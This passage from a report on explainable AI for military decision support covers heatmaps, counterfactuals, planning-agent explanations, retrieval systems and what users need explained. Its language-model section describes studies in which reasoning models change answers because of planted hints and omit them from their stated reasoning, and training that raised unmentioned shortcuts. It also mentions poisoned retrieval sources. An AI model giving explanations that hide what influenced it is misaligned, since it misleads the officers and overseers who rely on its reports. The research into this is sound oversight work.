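A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. Software finds these changes by altering or removing inputs and running the model again. For example, the same vessel might score 0.30 without the heading information. If the alert threshold is 0.50, there would then be no alert. The officer now knows that the alert depends on the heading, and can check the heading.

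But without the speed information, the score would also be below the threshold, at 0.20. Both statements are true, and a system that displays only one of them will influence what the officer checks. Removing an input is also different from changing it. The score of 0.30 is an average over many possible headings, so the officer cannot use it to work out what would happen if the vessel turned ten degrees away. To find that out, the software has to run the model with the new heading.

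Rudin also objects that the smallest change for the model may not be the smallest for the person affected. A bank might tell an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured a loan, but a different change might have been easier for that applicant. People also know things that are not in the database. An officer who knows about the shipping lane may need to work out how much it should lower the score, and one counterfactual does not show this.

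Software can instead show past cases that resemble the present one, such as five earlier vessels and what each turned out to be. It can find them by comparing the model's internal description of the new vessel with stored descriptions and retrieving the closest. Officers can then draw on their own experience. But users have to guess which similarities mattered to the model, as The Health Care Blog points out about medical images. An officer may assume the model matched five photographs by the vessels' hulls when it matched them by the glare from the water.

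### Heatmaps, fidelity and plausibility

A heatmap is a form of attribution for images. It colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover one patch at a time and run the model again, which tends to take longer. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested heatmap methods on photographs. Covering patches took 44.9 seconds per map, while the method they preferred took 12.4 seconds.

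Heatmaps are good at revealing that a network relies on the wrong part of a picture. Networks that recognise vehicles in radar images score about 99% on an older standard test. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports 63.3% accuracy on a newer and much larger set of images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, even with the vehicles removed. Earlier researchers had found that heatmaps for the older test highlighted the background for most vehicle types. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the fault to background textures that happen to go with particular types. The wolf classifier that relied on snow had the same fault. A developer who sees it in a heatmap knows that the training data need attention.

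A heatmap that highlights the vehicle in an image is weak evidence that the network works properly. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog that look almost the same, although one presents the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute.

The saliency map for "husky" is plausible because it highlights the parts of the dog that a person would look at. The map for "flute" highlights nearly the same parts and would convince nobody, so most of the husky map's plausibility comes from its label and from what the viewer knows about dogs. The two maps do not settle the separate question of fidelity. Both could correctly show which parts of the image the network used without showing how it used them or why it chose "husky". An analyst who sees a highlighted vehicle under the label "rocket launcher" should therefore also ask for the map for "irrigation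 rig". Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct label.

An explanation can also be convincing without fidelity. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and does not use race. Since both inputs correlate with race in the data, someone could build a second model that uses race and makes nearly the same predictions. Using the second model to explain the first would wrongly attribute a man's predicted arrest to his being black. Fidelity therefore requires more than matching outputs. At sea, an explanation might similarly cite a vessel's flag when the model used only its speed and route.

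Kuturin and colleagues tested heatmaps by deleting the highlighted region and checking whether the model's score changed. No version of gradient-CAM, a popular family of methods, showed an advantage over a random map. They studied the detection of AI-generated photographs, and the ranking of methods changed when they switched to another version of their detector, so the result may not carry over to military images. But it is a reason to test an explanation method on the system that will use it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, a project with US Air Force funding, current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

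Rudin goes further and argues that an added explanation can never have perfect fidelity, because a complete one would be the model itself. This is right about explanations meant to approximate the whole model. If such an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. But a narrower explanation can be completely accurate. For example, the statement that the vessel would score 0.30 without its heading describes one result of running the model, and anyone with access to the model and its background records can check it.

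### Accounts of a planning agent's choices

When software plans a series of actions, people tend to ask why it chose one action and not another. Madumal, Miller and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed a way to answer such questions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and armies. It had learned by trial and error, so there was no written plan to consult.

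The researchers first drew a graph of what influences what. For example, supply depots affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. During training, their software estimated the strength of each link. To explain an action, it follows the links from that action to the goal and reports the beginning and end of the chain.

Suppose a user asks why the agent, which has one supply depot, did not build barracks. The software simulates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice and finds that the agent would then have three depots. The user reads that more depots are desirable at this point because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

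Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people recruited online. The participants watched clips of the game, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. Those who had read the causal explanations scored an average of 10.90 out of 16, while those without explanations scored 8.53. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so the second group had learned very little from watching the game. Explanations that only named the relevant quantities raised the average to 8.97, which was not a significant improvement. The causal explanations did not significantly increase trust.

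If the graph behind these explanations leaves out an important link, the software will follow the wrong chain and produce a sentence that reads as well as a correct one. The simplified game had four actions and nine quantities, and a military campaign has many more. The fitted equations predicted the agent's next action 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but at best 56.9% for a simulated walking robot. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also identifies the hand-made graph as the method's shortcoming, and describes later systems that learn a graph from the agent's experience.

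The University of Melbourne has also developed explanations for military commanders, with funding from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Its *Explaining AI decisions* reports that people working with an AI planning agent allocated resources better and trusted the agent more when they saw its explanations, but gives no figures for the improvement. The extra trust was useful only to the extent that the agent's advice was reliable. A three-year project on complex maritime situations followed, to help intelligence analysts judge whether a decision and the information behind it are trustworthy.

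Another approach is to design the planner so that it records its reasons as it works. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose this for robots, though they had not yet built the system. A central program holds explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Engineers write the plans in advance, and new information triggers them. All the robot's data pass through this program, which stores the sensor readings, the beliefs drawn from them, and the event that triggered each plan.

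One example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. An operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B. The log shows that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B, and that the rover must not hit obstacles. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to some other point. The software tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports the rule that blocks it, such as the minimum distance from a waste drum. In a headquarters, a similar log might show that a report of a damaged bridge led the software to reroute a supply convoy.

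A full log can be too long to be useful. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that fetches its staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, two parts are enough: its own card was available, and it preferred to use that one. Winikoff found some evidence that people prefer the shorter answers. But he found no clear benefit from giving explanations at all, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

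Logs of this kind should have high fidelity for the planning itself, because they record the beliefs and plans the program uses to choose its actions. They record much less about where the beliefs came from. Luckcuck and colleagues restrict neural networks to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. If a network mistakes an irrigation rig for a rocket launcher, the log will correctly record that a belief about a launcher triggered the plan, but the belief will still be false.

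### Source data and confidence

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle. Decision support software can do the same by linking each output to the video frame, radar track or report behind it. The user can then check the evidence without understanding the model, though this is much easier with a photograph than with phone records. But a link can point to a real report that does not support the output, or that had little influence on it. Language models often attach links to written reasons, and those reasons need separate treatment.

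A calibrated confidence score shows how often similar outputs are right. A neural network's raw score is not necessarily a probability. Engineers compare the scores with known answers and rescale them so that about 70% of the vehicles with a score of 0.70 for "launcher" are launchers. As The Health Care Blog points out, this does not help anyone understand the decision, but it can help an officer decide which of twelve vehicles to check first.

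Calibration can fail when conditions change. Kuturin and colleagues calibrated a detector that estimates the probability that a photograph is AI-generated, and one version was almost perfect on its test images. When they gave it AI-generated photographs in their original file format, it assigned them a median probability of 0.0004 of being AI-generated. The detector had learned to recognise traces of how the researchers had processed the files, and its confidence scores did not show this.

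The table compares the main kinds of explanation. The costs are approximate and depend on the model and the hardware.

| Kind | Question it answers | Cost in time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | What rules does the system follow? | Long to build, quick to read | Users take its rules for facts about the world |
| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute? | From under a second to several minutes per case | Credits hide combinations of inputs or change between runs |
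| Image heatmap | Which part of the picture mattered? | Often several seconds or more per image | The map looks the same for a wrong label |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the output? | One extra run for a single change, more for a search | It shows one of several possible changes |
| Similar past cases | What does this case resemble? | Quick to retrieve, slower to compare | Users guess wrongly which similarity mattered |
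| Causal account | Why this action and not another? | Experts must first draw or check the graph | The graph leaves out an important link |
| Log of goals and events | What triggered this plan? | Designers must build it in, then it is quick to consult | It correctly records a false belief |
| Calibrated confidence | How often are outputs like this right? | Engineers fit it in advance, then almost none | It stops being accurate in new conditions |
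| Link to source data | What evidence is there for this output? | Quick to display, but the user needs time to check it | The source does not support the output |

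## Can a language model explain its own advice?

A language model is software that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, and armed forces reportedly already use some in operations. A staff officer can ask such a system which of two bridges to take, and then ask why. The reply is usually fluent, and reading it takes no training, unlike reading a chart of SHAP credits.

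SHAP values and heatmaps come from examining the model itself. When an officer asks a language model why it recommended the northern bridge, the model generates more text from the conversation so far, including its own recommendation. No step in this process examines the computation that produced the recommendation. The model's training data probably contain many passages in which planners justify a crossing by the state of the roads, so it can write a plausible paragraph about roads whether or not they affected the recommendation. Someone still has to test the explanation's fidelity.

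Many recent models are "reasoning models", which write a long working text, called the chain of thought or thinking text, before giving the user a shorter answer. The thinking text is more likely than a justification written afterwards to reflect how the model reached its answer, because the model uses it as input when producing that answer. But the answer can still depend on things that the thinking text leaves out.

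### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its answer by adding an influence themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, say B. Then they ask again with an extra sentence at the start, which claims that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, an option picked at random from those the model did not choose. If the model now answers D, the extra sentence very probably caused the change. The score is the share of these switches in which the model's written reasoning gives the extra sentence as a reason.

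A language model used in a headquarters could be swayed by an officer's opinion and leave that out of its explanation. For example, a colonel might type "I think they'll come by the coast road" and ask for the enemy's most likely route. The model might then recommend preparing for an attack along the coast road, citing terrain and fuel but not the colonel's remark.

The AI company Anthropic ran a test of this kind on two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no safer than a short one.

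Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 questions with six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The average rate was 53.9% when the hint was a suggested answer, like the colonel's remark, and only 35.5% for another type of hint. These results matter for armies with closed networks, which cannot send classified material to a commercial service and have to run a model themselves.

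The measured rates depend partly on who or what judges the reasoning. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is a large difference, but the best and worst models were 50 points apart, so the choice of model probably makes a real difference.

Which text the user sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of them, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no words related to the hint in about two thirds of the cases. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since a short answer has to leave things out. Counting words can also overstate how faithfully a text reflects the model's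 reasoning, because a model may mention a hint, such as a professor's view, in a final check without having relied on it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can describe some influences accurately and omit another, but in these tests the omitted influence is the one that changed the answer. If the colonel's remark shifted the recommendation towards the coast road, the staff could read an accurate paragraph about terrain and would still think the software had reached the colonel's conclusion independently.

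How often a model omits an influence from its reasoning also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles. The model mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints in its reasoning but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring a model. This seems right for an investigator who reads thousands of records to find a recurring fault, but it is less reassuring for an officer who has one recommendation and cannot tell whether its explanation is incomplete.

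Planted hints are artificial, but similar faults occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that reached an answer through a plainly illogical step and did not mention the flaw. The researchers had the models check their own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, which the researchers take as evidence that the strongest models can recognise such errors. But it also flagged 40 of its other 56 responses. A staff that used the model to check explanations this way would catch the bad ones but spend most of its time on false alarms.

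Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An army that trained a model to write reasoning its officers approve of would run a similar risk, because the model could learn to leave out whatever they dislike.

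For some questions, engineers can avoid the problem. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. If an officer asks which of five depots can supply a convoy by noon, the program shows exactly how the system got its answer, and the officer can check the distances and speeds in it. The method does not work for open-ended questions, such as whether an enemy withdrawal is a trick.

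### Guessing

An explanation can match what the model computed and still contain false statements about the world. Language models often produce an answer when they lack the relevant fact, and a guessed missile range looks the same as a correct one.

The firm Artificial Analysis tests models with factual questions on many subjects. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

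A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the second-highest number of correct answers on the same test, after Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives about 18 wrong answers and the second gives two. The first model is more useful to an analyst who checks every answer, but the second may be safer for one who has no time to check.

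### Two Brazilian designs

One way to reduce guessing is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a set of approved documents and writes its answer from the passages it finds. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) use it in a system for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who use a technical manual to identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures. The system runs on a laptop with no internet connection.

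Before anyone uses the system, software divides the manual into overlapping passages, reads the labels in its diagrams and writes a description of each diagram. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds the 20 passages closest to it in meaning, rescores them with a slower, more precise method, and gives up to five of the highest-scoring passages to a language model. The analyst can also submit an image, which goes to a model that handles pictures. The planned screen shows a structured answer with citations to the manual. The system stores each passage's document title and page number so the analyst can look it up. Dantas and colleagues do not describe a confidence score for the answer.

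The system and four analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas. Three analysts got all ten right, while the fourth analyst and the system each got eight. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, and 20.3 minutes when it also had to write two to four lines of justification. It got eight right in both cases.

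A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored seven out of ten when it answered with letters alone and five when it had to justify its choices. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification makes the model more likely to choose a wrong answer that fits the mistake. A difference of two questions is weak evidence, and the runs with justifications also used a setting that makes the output more random. Still, asking a model to explain its advice may change that advice.

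The four analysts wrote a target report by hand, without using the system, and rated the mental demand at 6.0 out of 7, which gives a baseline for a later comparison. The test used text questions, so it does not show how well the system handles reconnaissance images. No one measured whether the system's justifications match the passages they cite, though Dantas and colleagues plan to add an automatic check for this.

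The system also adapts to its users. If an analyst gives an answer a thumbs-down and adds a comment, the comment becomes a rule for later answers. In one test, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and soon got them. This is convenient, but it improves answers only in ways that users notice, and analysts will notice a messy layout much more readily than a citation that does not support its sentence.

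*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious design for Brazil's navy, army and air force. A central program would divide a commander's request into smaller tasks and pass them to specialised AI agents, each with access to only some of the data. To assess a threat, the agents would combine radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports. The commander would see an estimate of how probable and how severe the threat is, and the chain of evidence behind that estimate. To help choose a supply route, the system would list the advantages and risks of each option. A person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect weapons or operations.

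This design has not been built, so there are no results. Braga and colleagues propose to test a future prototype in a simulated exercise. Their measures would include how much time it saves, how well its recommendations match those of experts, and how often people overrule it. They would also measure traceability, the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence to their sources. A system could score 100% on traceability even if its evidence did not support its conclusions. Braga and colleagues do not explain how they would check that a threat estimate of 80% is right about 80% of the time.

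### A source for every claim

Suppose a picture shows an antenna, a cabin and a generator on a hill. A free-text rationale might read: "This is probably an early-warning radar, given the equipment, the position and recent activity in the area." An analyst may or may not find this convincing, but it contains little they can check.

A source-linked rationale would divide the case into separate claims and link each to its source. The claim that a generator stands beside the cabin would link to the part of the picture that shows it. The claim that early-warning radars have these three components would link to a page of the manual. The third claim, that a receiver picked up a radar signal from the hill on Tuesday, would link to the receiver's log. The analyst opens the log, sees that the signal came from the next valley, and rejects the third claim.

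The analyst can decide whether the claims that pass checking justify calling the site a radar, as with a colleague's written argument. The links do not show how the software usually behaves, so they give little help in predicting its next mistake. An officer with twenty seconds will probably see the links but not open them.

Links cannot show evidence that the system left out. In the design by Dantas and colleagues, the language model receives at most five passages. If a sixth passage explained that civilian weather stations can have the same three components, the answer could cite the manual correctly and still mislead. Designers could display the rejected passages or run a second search for evidence against the conclusion. Either would help only if the collection contained the missing evidence, and the hill's weather station might be known only to someone who used to live nearby.

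A link also does not make its source reliable, and language models are poor at judging reliability. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models gave more credence to sources that described their methods in a careful-sounding way, but gave about as much to sources with impossible statistics as to sources with valid ones. Writing out their reasoning first did not help. As Braga and colleagues point out, an enemy could also plant false information in the documents that a system searches, and the link would then lead to a real page with a false statement on it.

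Finally, the conclusion may not come from the cited sources. The system by Dantas and colleagues gives the model up to 100 earlier messages from the conversation along with the passages from the manual. If the analyst wrote an hour ago that the site was surely a radar, that remark could sway the answer as the Stanford professor's opinion did, and no link would point to it. The software could check for this by deleting the remark and asking again. When answering with a single letter, the system took about 43 seconds per question and was set to always pick the most likely next word, so a different answer would probably be due to the remark and not to chance.

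## What do military users need explained?

An analyst who doubts a label can check it against the receiver's log, but other people also depend on that label. A planner may use it to plan a strike, a commander may authorise the strike, and a legal adviser may have to say whether the strike is lawful. An investigator may review the label months later. The table lists the questions each of them would probably ask about software that labels rocket launchers and proposes how to destroy them. The times are approximate because they vary with the operation.

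| Role | Decision | Time available | Likely questions | Explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is the label right? | Seconds to minutes | What did the software detect, where and when? | A link to the evidence, with doubtful parts marked |
| Planner | Which plan should the staff recommend? | Minutes in flight, up to months in a headquarters | Why this plan and not the one I expected? | A comparison of both plans under the same assumptions |
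| Commander | Should the action go ahead? | Often minutes | What will probably happen, and what could go wrong? | A short account of the expected result and the main doubts |
| Legal adviser | Is the action lawful? | Minutes for one strike, months for a review of the system | What does the software mistake for a launcher? | Known types of error, and the evidence for this target |
| Tester or investigator | Is the system fit for use, or why did it fail? | Weeks or months | When does it fail, and what did the user see? | Test results, borderline cases and a full record |

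Few public studies have asked military users what they need explained. In most of these, small groups saw a mock-up of software that didn't exist yet, so the findings show what users expect to need.

### Checking one output

Watchstanders, the staff on duty in a US Coast Guard command centre, take radio calls from people in trouble at sea and must quickly work out what has happened, much as the analyst does. *Explainable AI Solutions for the U.S. Coast Guard Command Center* (Haque, Lapadula and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed AI tools with watchstanders in Boston. The team used participatory design, in which future users help choose what to build. They interviewed the watchstanders, observed them during a simulated rescue, and asked everyone for at least ten ideas about how AI or automation could help. Some ideas were about which boats or aircraft to send,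 but when the watchstanders voted, they ranked automatic data entry first.

Groups of watchstanders then drew storyboards of three possible tools, once with the AI working well and once with it working badly. Throughout the study, they worried about callers' privacy, the time they would spend correcting the AI's text, and who would be liable if the AI failed.

In one of the resulting mock-ups, software transcribes a call about a boat with no oars. It writes "no, ours" instead of "no oars" and underlines the words to mark them as uncertain. Another screen highlights the parts of the transcript that led to a line in the case record. The watchstanders liked being able to check the record this way. One said, "You can go directly to the source in the transcript." But they suggested removing the transcript from the screen during a live call, because it could distract or bias them.

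Intelligence analysts have to defend their conclusions to other people. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), based on interviews with six experienced analysts, argues that analysts need to see the process behind an output as well as the reasons for it. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* describes a report that recommends tailoring explanations to each person's expertise, because technical explanations tend to focus on mathematics.

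### Comparing plans

Cyber protection teams defend US military networks. Their planners must find out which systems a mission relies on, how an attacker might reach them, and what the team should do first. Some teams receive a task a year or more ahead, while others must react at once. Around 2020, researchers on a US Defense Department project interviewed more than 20 team members and other people involved in this work. Interviewees repeatedly said that useful data existed but nobody had time to analyse it. The researchers therefore designed an AI "junior analyst" that would search old incident reports, match them with attackers' known habits, and predict an attacker's next step.

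The human planner, as senior analyst, would have questions at every stage, such as why the software treated two networks as similar, why it ranked one weakness above another, which clues point to a particular group of attackers, and whether an enemy could have planted them. Planners have to brief the answers up the chain of command, so they cannot use a prediction they are unable to justify.

Ten experts reviewed mock-up screens in three sessions and consistently asked to be able to edit the information. Network maps were often out of date, and a planner might know that a certain alarm goes off harmlessly whenever a system starts up. An explanation could show that the software had treated this alarm as an attack, but the planner would also need a way to correct the mistake.

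Planners also compare the software's plan with their own. When the two differ, *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) argues that users should be able to put the action they expected into the plan and compare the results, because a plain-language account of the algorithm's steps will not explain the difference. Suppose a planner expected a convoy to cross the northern bridge, but the software chose the southern one. If the software plans again with the northern bridge and the convoy arrives two hours late, the planner has an explanation they can check. Users could try endless alternatives, so the software also has to guide them towards useful ones.

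A fighter pilot who leads a group of drones may have to compare plans in flight. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports on interviews and workshops with German Air Force pilots but does not state how many took part. The pilots saw a mock-up of software that monitors a mission and offers new plans when, for example, the risk exceeds a preset limit. They liked the summaries of each plan but found the risk information too detailed. They wanted more information on the map and preferred a schematic map of the drones' tasks to a written schedule.

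The pilots thought it especially important to be able to give the system new instructions efficiently, such as a new no-fly zone or a rule to keep half the drones within a certain distance of their own aircraft. They wanted to change a plan by adjusting priorities, for instance by putting the assigned tasks ahead of timing, and to leave as much of the flying as possible to the drones.

### Authorising an action

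*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes software that would compare courses of action in simulated battles. Commanders and their staffs would see each plan's probability of success, expected damage and reliability. They would also see how the software arrived at these results, in which phase of the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage, and what may need adjusting. Designers set these requirements without a study of commanders, but the breakdown by phase seems useful. If it showed that a promising plan fails when the river crossing is late, for example, a commander would know what to watch and what to ask the engineers.

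Commanders often get their explanation from staff rather than from a screen. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals, including former military personnel, who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. One interviewee, who had worked with predictive models for intelligence analysis, did not want to tell a commander, "I do not really know how this answer came out". This person changed the model's inputs to see what happened, compared the answer with a separate analysis, and did not use tools that still made no sense.

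The interviewees spoke more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own needs. An analyst must therefore be able to repeat an explanation in a briefing, where the commander probably can't open the source links but can ask what the analyst checked.

When software nominates targets, the commander also needs to know what could end up on the list. A commander using the launcher software, for example, needs to know that it may list irrigation rigs. Similarly, the campaign group Article 36 wants commanders who use autonomous weapons to understand what falls within a weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody intends to hit, but does not expect them to be programmers.

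### Legal advice, testing and investigation

The closest evidence on legal advisers also comes from Hoffman and colleagues. Some of their interviewees had worked on contracts, litigation or regulation, which is different from advising on strikes. The researchers used the interviews to compile a "Playbook" of what people in each role need. Lawyers need to know a system's biases and assumptions, the conditions in which it works, and the features it relies on. They must be able to explain the system to clients, and they need access to engineers and experienced users they trust.

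A military legal adviser would probably ask which civilian objects the software mistakes for launchers, and how the staff ruled them out in this case. Testers can answer the first question months ahead, so the adviser can spend the few minutes before a strike on the second. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* raises the further question of whether relying on an output that nobody can explain taints the human decision. To advise on that, the adviser would also need to know what other evidence the commander had.

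According to the Playbook, testers need to understand how a system's outputs change with its inputs and what its performance measures mean. They also need access to the developers when the system does something bizarre. Trainers need a large collection of edge cases (situations near the limits of what the system can handle) so they can teach users to recognise them.

At least 11 of the 18 interviewees wanted to know about the data, such as what the system had been trained on and whether it suited current conditions. Most comments concerned how a system works in general, whereas explainable AI research mostly produces local explanations, such as heatmaps, of why a system produced one output. The comments may reflect the interview questions, which asked how AI systems work, and the interviewees' backgrounds, since many had built or evaluated systems. Users still need local explanations in some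 cases, such as when an analyst is unsure about a vehicle on the screen.

Air traffic controllers (ATCOs) offer a civilian comparison for what people need explained after the event. They make quick decisions that others may review, although they do not face an enemy who tries to deceive them. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports online sessions of two to three and a half hours with eight licensed controllers from four countries. Each controller imagined an AI system that detected a conflict between two aircraft and advised turning one and changing the other's altitude. The researchers then described 11 goals a controller might have and asked whether each called for an explanation.

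All eight controllers wanted an explanation to help them write a report, seven wanted one to justify the decision to a supervisor, and six wanted one to learn from the AI. Only one wanted an explanation when the advice matched the controller's own view. Yet the controllers ranked reports and talks with supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals, and safety as the most important. With only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

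Only half of the controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the AI. This fits poorly with Baum and colleagues' argument, which depends mainly on cases of disagreement. One controller saw no need for an explanation after rejecting the advice, while another thought an explanation could completely change the decision. The second controller has the better case if there is time to read the explanation, because people who reject advice without learning the reasons for it may never find out that it was right.

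### A model with three levels

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, offered the US Army a general account of what an operator should be able to see. Their model covers "agents", meaning robots or software that pursue a goal with some independence. It adapts the three parts of situation awareness, which slides from the US National Academies turn into plain questions:

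- **Level 1:** What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? The operator sees its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- **Level 2:** Why is the agent doing it? The operator sees its reasoning and the constraints it considered.
- **Level 3:** What should the operator expect to happen? The operator sees the predicted results, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in these predictions.

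Suppose software recommends sending a convoy by the northern road. The recommendation belongs to level 1. Level 2 adds that there is fog on the southern road and that the convoy must arrive by noon. Level 3 adds that the convoy is expected to arrive at 11:40, give or take 15 minutes.

Chen and colleagues do not expect this information to always increase trust, since it may reveal that an agent is unreliable. They also treat the levels as separate kinds of information, so an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected result. This would suit the targeting officer with twenty seconds per vehicle. But it leaves out level 2, so an officer could sensibly approve the northern road without being able to say why it was better than the southern one.

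### What users want beyond the three levels

The model does cover a system's known limits. Chen and colleagues include reliability, likelihood of error and past performance in level 3. They address the age of data less directly, by describing a study by Rovira and colleagues in which a display coloured information green, yellow or red by reliability, with older information counted as less reliable. But an analyst who sees yellow cannot tell whether the picture is old or was taken in bad weather.

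The definitions of the three levels leave out both training data and the link to the original evidence that the watchstanders valued. Past performance is a poor substitute for information about training data, because software with an excellent record in the desert would still have that record when first used over farmland, even if its training data included no farmland.

Level 2 can include trade-offs between alternatives, but planners also want to try alternatives that the software did not consider. Chen and colleagues recommend letting operators change assumptions and compare solutions in a "what if" mode, although they list these as qualities of a good interface, not as part of any level. *Quenching thirst for human machine teaming guidance*, from the US research organisation MITRE, includes both abilities among its ten main themes, as "Directability" and "Exploring the Solution Space".

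Chen's team later revised the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) so that information flows both ways. For example, if an agent shows that it is planning around three constraints, an operator who has read a new intelligence report can tell it to ignore one of them. This is much closer to what the cyber experts and the German pilots asked for.

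A better display would not meet every need. Many of the people Hoffman and colleagues interviewed wanted to talk to the engineers. One had sat beside a developer to ask "dumb questions" and had found strangers' YouTube videos clearer than any other explanation of the models.

### Where needs conflict

People who make decisions under time pressure tend to want short explanations, while those who review the decisions want complete ones. The European Union's aviation regulator separates explanations for operators from those for designers and auditors. The controllers similarly suggested showing a few keywords during live work, perhaps behind a "Why?" button, and a fuller account with pictures when they replay the traffic later. But people may press the button only if they already suspect a problem.

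Users in a hurry may still want more of some kinds of information. The German pilots wanted less detail about risk but more on the map. It can also be hard to predict which details will help. In a simulation that Chen's team describes in the 2018 article, software advised changing a convoy's route and gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When people knew little about the alternative route, the reason improved their choices. Adding the age of the report, as in "1 hour", removed the benefit. The researchers suspect that people found the time hard to interpret, and people cannot tell from "1 hour" whether the fog has lifted. When an analyst asks how old the data is, the system may therefore also need to explain what the age implies.

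The same prediction may also need different wording for different people. Chen and colleagues recommend describing military outcomes by their chance of success, because people tend to take greater risks when thinking about losses. But Hoffman and colleagues found that people need to know how a system fails as much as how it works. A commander might see that a plan has a 90% chance of success, while a legal adviser needs to know what happens in the other 10% of cases and whom failure would harm.

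Some people do not want an explanation at all. Hoffman and colleagues report in their summary that only about half of their interviewees always wanted explanations or needed better ones. In their detailed results, just three explicitly wanted to know how the AI works, although 11 described circumstances in which they or others would need to look into the technical details. These counts measure different things, so they do not show how many military users want explanations, but they suggest that some users would not benefit from a panel that always displays one.

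Reports written after an event create another conflict. Two of the air traffic controllers thought that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me", but an investigator needs an impartial account. A complete technical log could also be unfair to the user. If the log contains a warning that the on-screen summary left out, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the commander ignored it. The record therefore has to show what the system computed and, separately, what each person saw before deciding.

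## How is explainability built into a design?

An explanation helps only if it reaches someone who can still change the decision, so designers have to study the decision before they choose what to explain. They can work in six steps:

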